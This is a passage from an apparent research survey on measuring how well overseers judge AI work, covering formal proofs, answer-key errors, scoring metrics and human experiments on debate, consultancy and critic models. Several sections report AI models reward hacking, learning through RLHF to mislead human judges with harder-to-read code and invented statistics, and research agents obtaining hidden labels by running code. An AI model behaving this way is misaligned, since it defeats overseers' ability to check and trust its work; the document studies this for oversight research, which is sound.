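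The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow a region of memory.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) complains that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified". Here the meaning is fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 of these test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, in a mathematical model of a Linux system with a RISC-V processor.

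People still have to judge how much these machine-checked proofs are worth. A library that returned wrong answers without crashing could still satisfy the specification. Each proof covers only the functions that the test program calls, in the way it calls them, so other uses of the library might crash. The proofs are also about code compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. Most phones and servers use other processors, for which the compiled code is different. People also have to judge whether the proofs' model of Linux and RISC-V is accurate.

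Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a method of compressing data. OpenNET reports that the proof shows the code conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. Such a proof can rule out some wrong answers as well as crashes. But RFC 1950 is written in English, so a person has to judge whether the formal version matches it. Converting a fuzz test automatically avoids most of that difficulty but gives a weaker guarantee.

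*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a smaller project. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formally describe one of Anthropic's software kits, mostly in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in the question, because their employer sells verification services. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run cannot yet show that the code is correct, because a proof applies only to its own formal model and specification. Anyone can confirm a reported bug by running the program, but believing that no bugs remain requires trusting that the formal description matches the code. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this problem by proving properties of the compiled code itself.

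### When the answer key is wrong

Some research questions have definite answers that no mechanical check can supply, so experts have to provide them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. The physicists who contributed the problems also supplied the solutions used as the answer key. The answers are numerical, so that grading doesn't rely on a language model to decide whether two formulas are the same.

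GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Its score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in all these cases the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Two other problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers had to accept answers based on different ones.

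If an experimenter had used the original key as the withheld verdict in an oversight experiment, overseers who correctly accepted Astra's answers to the disputed problems would have been charged with false acceptances, and the most accurate overseers would have lost the most marks. Errors in the key caused most of its initial disagreements with Astra, and this will become more common as models make fewer mistakes than the experts who mark them.

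Comparing a translated program with its original avoids this problem. The checker can be wrong, as R2C2's false alarms showed, but it can catch the AI's mistakes without being better at translating than the AI.

The physicists could settle their disagreements with Astra by going back over a calculation, but much of physics offers nothing so definite to check. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has constructed a theory and found a good question to ask about it. An answer key can show whether that calculation is right, but not whether it was worth doing. In the group's experience, current agents asked for new problems dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting, though the group could not quantify this.

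### Checked work without an overseer

These projects all tested the AI's work, but none measured how well an overseer could judge it. Li and colleagues ran hidden tests on their translations, but nobody first read each translation and decided whether to accept it. ACToR's second agent looks for faults, but it can run both programs, so it sees the result of the check while it works. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof without anyone having to judge the argument by reading it.

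Successful projects also provide few of the mistakes that such a measurement needs. An overseer who carefully checked and approved all 239 no-crash proofs would have the same perfect record as one who approved them without looking. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs a mixture of right and wrong outputs, and the overseer must judge each one before the verdict is known. The first drafts in Li and colleagues' study would be good material because they look finished and pass the tests their author had, and a machine has already found inputs on which many of them fail.

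## How to test an overseer against a withheld verdict

To measure the overseer as well as the AI's work, an experimenter can follow six steps:

1. Choose tasks that the overseer cannot do reliably alone.
2. Have a stronger model produce outputs, some right and some wrong.
3. Run the mechanical check on every output.
4. Hide the verdicts from the overseer.
5. Have the overseer accept or reject each output, both with the oversight method and without it.
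6. Compare these decisions with the verdicts.

The steps are simple, but a mistake in one of them can change the result by more than the oversight method does.

### Choosing tasks and outputs

An overseer who can already do the task doesn't need an oversight method, so experimenters should measure the overseer's own ability first. Kenton and colleagues had their judge model solve the mathematics problems alone. It got about 67% right, while the model it was judging could reach about 77% when trained on the correct answers. Human overseers vary more. In each half of the trial by Bowman and colleagues, one of the five participants did far better without help than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions) and also beat the model. The researchers excluded both people from the results because sandwiching needs participants weaker than the model.

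The wrong outputs should be mistakes that a model really made. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models as reviewers of circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware language. Each design had a version that passed a simulation and a version that failed it. The reviewer saw one version at a time, along with the specification, and could not run the simulation. For 42 designs, Mahmud compared mistakes made by AI code generators with artificial ones made by changing a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real mistakes and 9 of 504 artificial ones. A changed operator may stand out more than a mistake in code that a model generated to look right. An experiment that relies on artificial faults will therefore tend to overstate how well the overseer finds mistakes.

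### What to keep from the overseer

An overseer judging a translated program must not run it alongside the original, because that would repeat the mechanical check. The overseer also must not see the scoring tests or any input that exposed a difference between the two programs. Experimenters have to enforce these rules, since AI research agents have sometimes obtained hidden labels by running code.

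The rules can be looser for other kinds of code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches (proposed changes) to Django, a Python web framework. Of these, 55 were wrong despite passing the benchmark's usual tests. The reviewers had no access to the internet, the scoring tests or the official fix, but they could run code and write their own tests. A reviewer who runs a patch still has to work out what the right output would be, whereas running a translation beside its original reveals almost the whole answer.

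Answers can also leak through a model's training. Before the reviews, Shen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5.5 only the descriptions of the problems and asked it to write the official fixes. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the descriptions, which suggests that it had seen many of the fixes in training. Remembering a fix did not seem to help, since reviews that drew on memory accepted 71% of wrong patches, against 46% for the other reviews. Patches for those problems may have been harder to judge, or the model may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered. Testing on newly written programs would avoid this leak.

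Forbidding the overseer to run the code makes the experiment artificial. Nobody reviewing the Rust version of Bun would have given up its million test assertions. The ban imitates the review of work that nobody can run, such as a research plan, but only imperfectly. Code has an exact meaning, so a patient overseer can still work through it by hand, which no one can do with a plan.

Being able to run the code does not guarantee good oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, and could test its code on their own inputs. Some saw evidence that revealed a defect and still failed to get it corrected.

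### Comparing decisions with and without the method

A model can judge the same output afresh under each condition, but a person would remember it. Experiments with people therefore usually have to use different outputs or different people for each condition, which means they need more outputs and more people.

Shen and colleagues had each model review every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Effort levels can be compared in the same way as oversight methods such as critique, though effort isn't itself an oversight method. Opus reached different decisions at low and high effort on 14 of the 55 wrong patches. High effort caught 13 of these, and low effort caught the other one. If effort made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to be caught at either level, and high effort would catch at least 13 of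 them in about one in 1,100 experiments. The other 41 wrong patches don't affect this calculation, because Opus made the same decision on them both times.

### Scoring 1,000 translations

Suppose a model produces 1,000 translations, of which 800 are equivalent to the original. The overseer accepts 760 of the 800 equivalent translations and 60 of the 200 that are not equivalent.

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. People who use the accepted work will care more about how much of it is right. If r is the share of all outputs that are right, A is the share of right outputs that the overseer accepts, and F is the false acceptance rate, then:

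share of accepted work that is right = rA / (rA + (1 − r)F)

In the example this is 760 out of 820, or 92.7%. Suppose the model then translates harder programs and gets only 40% of them right. With the same two error rates, the overseer accepts 380 right translations and 180 wrong ones, so only 67.9% of the accepted work is right. Training the model to win the overseer's approval can lower this share further through reward hacking. If training doubles the false acceptance rate to 60%, the overseer accepts 360 wrong translations and only 51.4% of the accepted work is right.

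The results from Shen and colleagues show the same effect. Of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort, 91.2% are right if a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, and 67.5% are right if half are wrong. Any claim about how much accepted work is right must therefore include how much of the incoming work was right.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor choice of single number for comparing overseers. The overseer in the example scores 90%, but one who accepted everything without looking would score 80%. The alternatives below use four counts: a (right and accepted), b (right and rejected), c (wrong and accepted) and d (wrong and rejected).

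- Balanced accuracy = ½ × (a/(a + b) + d/(c + d))
- Macro-F1 = a/(2a + b + c) + d/(2d + b + c)
- Matthews correlation = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Balanced accuracy is the average of the overseer's accuracy on right outputs and accuracy on wrong outputs. The F1 score for either class combines the share of that class the overseer identifies with the share of the outputs the overseer assigns to the class that belong there. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores. Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect decisions, 0 for decisions unrelated to the verdicts, and −1 for decisions that are always wrong.

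| Measure | 80% right, 30% false acceptance | 40% right, 30% false acceptance | 40% right, 60% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted work that is right | 92.7% | 67.9% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 80.0% | 62.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Only balanced accuracy stays the same when the proportion of wrong outputs changes but the overseer does not. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges partly for this reason. In one of their examples, a judge that catches 57% of rule violations scores higher on both accuracy and macro-F1 than one that catches 76%, because violations are rare and the second judge raises more false alarms.

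Kenton and colleagues tracked their judge during training with Matthews correlation, which uses all four counts and falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. They treated a falling correlation as the sign of reward hacking.

None of these numbers accounts for how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false rejection may waste an afternoon, while a false acceptance may put a security hole into a browser. Shen and colleagues suggest that future studies give false acceptances more weight and set that weight in advance. Reporting the two error rates separately lets readers apply their own weights.

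Some experiments ask the overseer for a probability that the output is right. *Calibration error* measures how far these probabilities are from the share of outputs that are right. The experimenter groups the outputs by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share that is right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the overseer says 95% for 600 translations, of which 540 are right, and 65% for another 400, of which 260 are right. The gaps are 5 percentage points and zero, so the error is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03.

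An overseer can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell right translations from wrong ones. If 80% of the translations were right, an overseer who said 80% for every one would have no calibration error. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), which scores AI judges of competition code, uses measures that would detect this problem, including how often a right answer gets a higher probability than a wrong one.

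### Uncertainty and errors in the verdicts

The 30% false acceptance rate is calculated from the 200 wrong translations, not all 1,000. The usual approximate 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about 24% to 36%. Halving its width would take 800 wrong translations. Shen and colleagues had 55 wrong patches, so the intervals around their rates are about 25 percentage points wide.

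The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that 533 pairs of programs in one widely used collection came from only 91 distinct tasks. When pairs share a task, a reviewer's misunderstanding of that task, or a single wrong label, can be counted several times.

The interval accounts only for chance, but the mechanical check can also be wrong. Suppose the tests missed faults in 50 of the 800 translations that passed. These faults are probably subtle, so suppose the overseer accepted 40 of the 50. The overseer would then have accepted 100 of 250 wrong translations, or 40%, which is outside the interval. The share of accepted work that is right would fall from 92.7% to 87.8%. A larger experiment with the same tests would narrow the interval around the wrong number. The estimate would be right only if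 the overseer accepted translations with missed faults at the same 30% rate as the other wrong translations.

False alarms in the check have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If 20 of the 200 "wrong" translations were actually equivalent and the overseer accepted 19 of them, the actual false acceptance rate would be 41 out of 180, or 23%. Mahmud ran into this problem when six circuit designs failed the simulation only because of quirks in how it ran. Those six accounted for half of all the faults that the reviewers had apparently missed.

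Farrag found a larger distortion in a study of whether AI reviewers reject more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code. The original study's software always skipped one set of tests, so faulty programs could count as correct. Under the original scoring, Farrag's reviewers rejected 20.3% of programs labeled correct when they had to explain and fix them. On audited programs with corrected labels, the same instructions led them to reject 5.9% of correct programs, compared with 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. The faulty scoring therefore affected the rejection rate far more than the change in instructions did.

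Shen and colleagues point out that if experimenters who suspect bad labels recheck only the cases where the overseer disagreed with the verdict, any corrections can only improve the overseer's score. They rechecked all 90 labels under written rules and changed 11, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

### How much of the gap a method closes

Four extra points of accuracy mean more when only five were available than when thirty were. *Performance gap recovered* expresses the gain as a share of what was possible:

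performance gap recovered = (result with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the overseer judges 90% of translations correctly alone and 94% with critique, and the ceiling is 100%, critique recovers 0.4 of the gap.

Studies choose different floors and ceilings, so their figures are hard to compare. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that debate recovered 60% of the gap in judge accuracy on questions about a text. The floor was a judge with no help, and the ceiling was a judge who could read the text. Kenton and colleagues report 45%, but they measured how many problems the trained model solved. Their floor was 72.6%, the model's best accuracy when trained with the judge alone. Debate raised this to 74.7%, and training on the correct answers, the ceiling, gave 77.3%. With the judge model's own 66.7% as the floor, debate would have recovered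 76% of the gap. The gap from their chosen floor to the ceiling was only 4.7 points, so a one-point error in the debate result would move the 45% figure by about 21 points.

### Whether the method rewards honesty

An overseer can score well without checking the model's work. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever the model says. In a quick trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be highly accurate. But the judge would offer no protection against a model that lied.

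They also call the usual comparison with consultancy a low bar, because half the time the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer.

They propose the *agent score difference*, which measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenter runs each question twice, once with the model arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Each time, the judge gives a probability for the answer that the model defended:

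agent score difference = log(probability when defending the right answer) − log(probability when defending the wrong answer)

If a judge gives 0.8 to a truthful model and 0.6 to a lying one, the difference in natural logs is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives 1 both times, so the difference is zero. In the translation example, a model would argue first that a translation is equivalent and then that it is not, and the withheld verdict would show which argument was true.

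Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which give a score between −2 and 2, because a probability of zero would make the logarithm infinite. Different forms of debate scored from 1.37 to 1.42. The judge alone scored 1.24, and a judge that read one argument without asking questions scored 1.23. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, which suggests that talking to a persuasive model made this judge easier to mislead. The experiment was small, and debate scored only slightly higher than the judge alone.

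The measure depends on whether current models can imitate a dishonest one when told to. It is also an average, so a method that usually rewards honesty could still let through the one piece of code that matters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst cases.

### Rejecting work for the right reason

An overseer who rejects nearly everything will catch most faults without understanding them. Mahmud checked the reasons reviewers gave for rejecting faulty circuit designs. Overall, 94% of the correct rejections named the real fault. But Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, rejected 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. A method that leads overseers to reject work without understanding its faults may stop working on harder tasks, where the signs that prompt those rejections no longer accompany real faults.

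Acceptances can also mislead. Shen and colleagues found that in 111 of 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the fault. Some of these reviewers may have reasonably decided that the original request didn't cover it. A method that only helps overseers find faults would not have changed these 111 decisions.

To check an overseer's reasons, experimenters need to know what is wrong with each output, not just that it is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) provides five datasets for this, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions that experts have marked as correct or flawed, and most also record where the error is or what it is. The model being tested has to classify a solution as correct or flawed and then identify any error, and a second model compares its explanation with the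 expert's.

An overseer who can tell correct solutions from flawed ones may still struggle to find the error. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at the first task but worse at the second. The hardest set contained arguments about short programs that reached the right conclusion about the code but misdescribed what was wrong with it. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these arguments and the human comparison group in 26%. Recchia and colleagues think some of these cases may be ambiguous, since the experts often disagreed. The labels could also help explain why debate fails on hard questions, by showing whether the debaters pointed to real errors or won by claiming errors that didn't exist.

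Translation makes it possible to check an overseer's reasons without expert labels. An overseer who rejects a translation can name an input on which the two programs should differ, and a machine can run both on it. For the magnitude functions, a correct answer would be −2,147,483,648. This check would also credit an overseer who found a real difference that the tests had missed.

### What stands in for translation

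No published experiment appears to test an oversight method on program translation or equivalence. The nearest studies measure how well models judge code without an oversight method. *EquiBench* (2025) asked 17 models whether the programs in each of 2,400 pairs were equivalent. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) used small programs that a machine had compared on every input in a fixed list. The judges correctly called a tie on all 96 equivalent pairs, so these programs were probably too easy to show whether an oversight method helps.

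Models already judge translations in other settings, but their judgments aren't scored against a withheld verdict. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) compared models' scores with human ratings. *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* (2026) used a model's equivalence ratings to help train a translation system, but not for the final scoring.

Experiments on oversight methods mostly use mathematics problems, competition code and reading questions, because these come with known answers or tests. In these tasks the overseer has to work out the right answer, usually from a short description in English. An overseer checking a program's translation instead has to find any place where a much longer text departs from the original program. A method that helps with the first job may help less with the second.

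## Experiments with human overseers

The chatbot trial by Bowman and colleagues was the first test of Cotra's sandwiching proposal. Five people from a data-labelling company answered exam questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, so they had to get the relevant information from the chatbot.

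Leaving out the strongest person in each group, people with the model did better than either did alone:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants learned to cross-examine the model by asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, or by posing each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked, but people overseeing uncheckable work would not get that feedback.

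Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a strategy in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's. That strategy works when people and models know different things, but it will work less well as models come to know nearly everything their overseers do.

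### Debate about a hidden story

Two 2022 papers by Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard QuALITY questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer debates and a stricter separation between debaters and judges. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge could read only their arguments and the short quotations they revealed, which the software marked as genuine.

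In the main experiment, nineteen people at New York University, including twelve from the university's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns debating and judging. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer was the one that earlier readers, who had no time limit, had all agreed on. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

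The judge decided when to stop and received this score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the score, enough to offset the penalty for three more rounds. Without this penalty, a judge could keep asking until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

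Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the evidence. More skilled debaters should therefore make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the two methods did equally well, perhaps because it was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, since the researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began, but the judges had more practice by then, which should have favoured consultancy.

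### Critics that look for bugs

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained a model to read a question and an answer and write a critique pointing out the answer's errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to the code that ChatGPT writes for users.

Researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques. To test it on code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, describe each bug, and check that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On bugs that a model had made by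 itself, raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Their critiques were also more thorough than those of contractors working alone.

All the test code contained a known bug, so the experiment measured how often reviewers found bugs but not how often they would have rejected correct code. Reviewers could often make that mistake when helped by a critic that invents bugs. A person had also already caught each of the natural bugs. There is less evidence about bugs that everyone misses, which matter more for oversight, though CriticGPT did find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had called flawless.

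### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win people's approval makes its mistakes harder for them to catch, which none of the experiments above did. It measured how well people could judge a model before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers routinely train models this way, and McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT.

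The experiments used a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice. The answer key again came from readers with no time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve puzzles from the APPS collection, which have an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

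Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with one of two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they imitated human approval. Because people in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's.

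After training, people judged the outputs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write tests. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the trained or the untrained model.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
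|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the trained model's work, but the work was hardly more correct. The false acceptance rates were measured only on questions that both models got wrong, so the trained model's wrong answers were not on harder questions. People had not become careless either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's work, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

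The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. One passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

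If Wen and colleagues had relied only on people's approval, they would have concluded that training had improved the model. Asking more people of the same kind would not have corrected this, because the model had learned to write programs that passed the checks such people make. Developers who inspected a few outputs themselves could also have been misled. The full test suite exposed the problem because its result did not depend on whether a program looked right.

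Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true answers and the full tests. Those models became more accurate, and people's false acceptance rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the increase, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result is limited because the reward was a weak mechanical check, which the researchers had designed to resemble what people do. It is not very surprising that people who relied on a few simple tests accepted programs trained to pass a few simple tests. But the experiment also showed that the effect carried over to tests the model had not been trained on, written by people who were trying to find faults.

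### A dispute over the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward model received no story at all, so it could not distinguish true answers from false ones. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

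They then repeated the training for the general reward with the full stories, a newer base model and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they reintroduced the missing-story problems but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing stories therefore explain most of the lost accuracy, though the older model may also have contributed to the reward hacking. They did not repeat the part with human judges.

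According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was an intentional part of a realistic design. But the original paper does not mention this, and a developer would normally try to give a model the text it has to answer questions about. People did accept more of the trained model's wrong answers, so the measured false acceptance rates still stand. However, the reading results come from a model that usually lacked the information it needed, so they are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

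The programming result is more reliable because the truncation was less severe, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut off. The software also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, so the size of the distortion is unknown. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

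### Overseers who expect the model to be right

Consultancy experiments usually make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real overseers mostly face a model that they know is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation by telling participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Experts had written or checked the answers.

In the first study, 192 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was right for three of the four. People got 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting its initial answer every time.

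Half of the participants first read arguments from the model for both answers, much like a one-round debate. The arguments did not improve overall accuracy, but they helped on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. It is still more relevant to oversight than overall accuracy, because someone who accepts every answer catches no mistakes.

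Many of the people who overcame a wrong answer did so by getting the model to contradict itself. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often.

The second study gave people a much better chance. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without 74%. The study had enough people for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions in 48, so the suggestions probably had no large benefit.

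Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A long answer contains many claims, and finding that some of them are true can make the conclusion seem more reliable than it is.

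Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer did harm, but an experimenter could easily test this by asking some overseers to reach their own view before seeing it.

### Debate about unfamiliar facts

Debate might help people overcome a mistaken belief, since the opposing debater has a reason to attack it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this and reports that debate led to more accurate judgements of disputed factual claims than consultancy did. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

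The claims there concerned COVID-19 and climate change, on which people may already hold strong views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects in science and technology. Its 507 participants, also from Prolific, each chose between a true and a false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government funded early research into such flights and then decided they were not viable. Participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again. Other groups answered a related question after the debate or discussed it with other judges.

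Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people. Consultancy left accuracy about the same among 80 people, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Consultancy still raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than debate's, which was from 58% to 68%.

The debate group started lower, so part of its gain could have come from people changing their minds at random, which would move any group towards 50%. The individual changes argue against this:

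| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People who talked to a consultant were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, while people who read a debate mostly abandoned wrong ones. Still, 42% of the debate readers' final answers were wrong. If all 92 people had guessed, they would have done at least this well in about one experiment in eleven.

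Combining judgements helped more. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and gave more weight to the more confident votes. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question with each other brought no further improvement.

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not statistically significant, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Even at 79.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more accurate than people, so these results do not show that people were the better judges, despite the paper's title. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had less to learn from a debate.

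No automatic check could determine whether these statements were true. The researchers wrote the true ones using sources such as NASA and invented plausible false ones, and no specialist checked either set. Looking up a settled fact is also easier than assessing a new research result, so the experiment reproduces an overseer's lack of knowledge better than it reproduces the difficulty of the work.

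### What the overseers lacked

The overseers in these experiments needed help for different reasons, which affects how much each result can tell us about reviewing a translated program.

| Experiment | Overseers included in the results | What they lacked | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 8 paid participants | Knowledge, or time to read | Stored answers |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 students and researchers | The story | Readers with no time limit |
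| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors with Python experience | Knowledge and skill | Bugs that people inserted or had already found |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 freelancers | Time to read | Readers with no time limit |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | 10 students | Skill and time | Full test suite |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 and 106 paid participants | Knowledge | Experts |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 paid participants | Knowledge | Published facts |

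Only the programming experiment used an automatic check, which could be no more reliable than its tests. The other results depend on people having answered the questions correctly.

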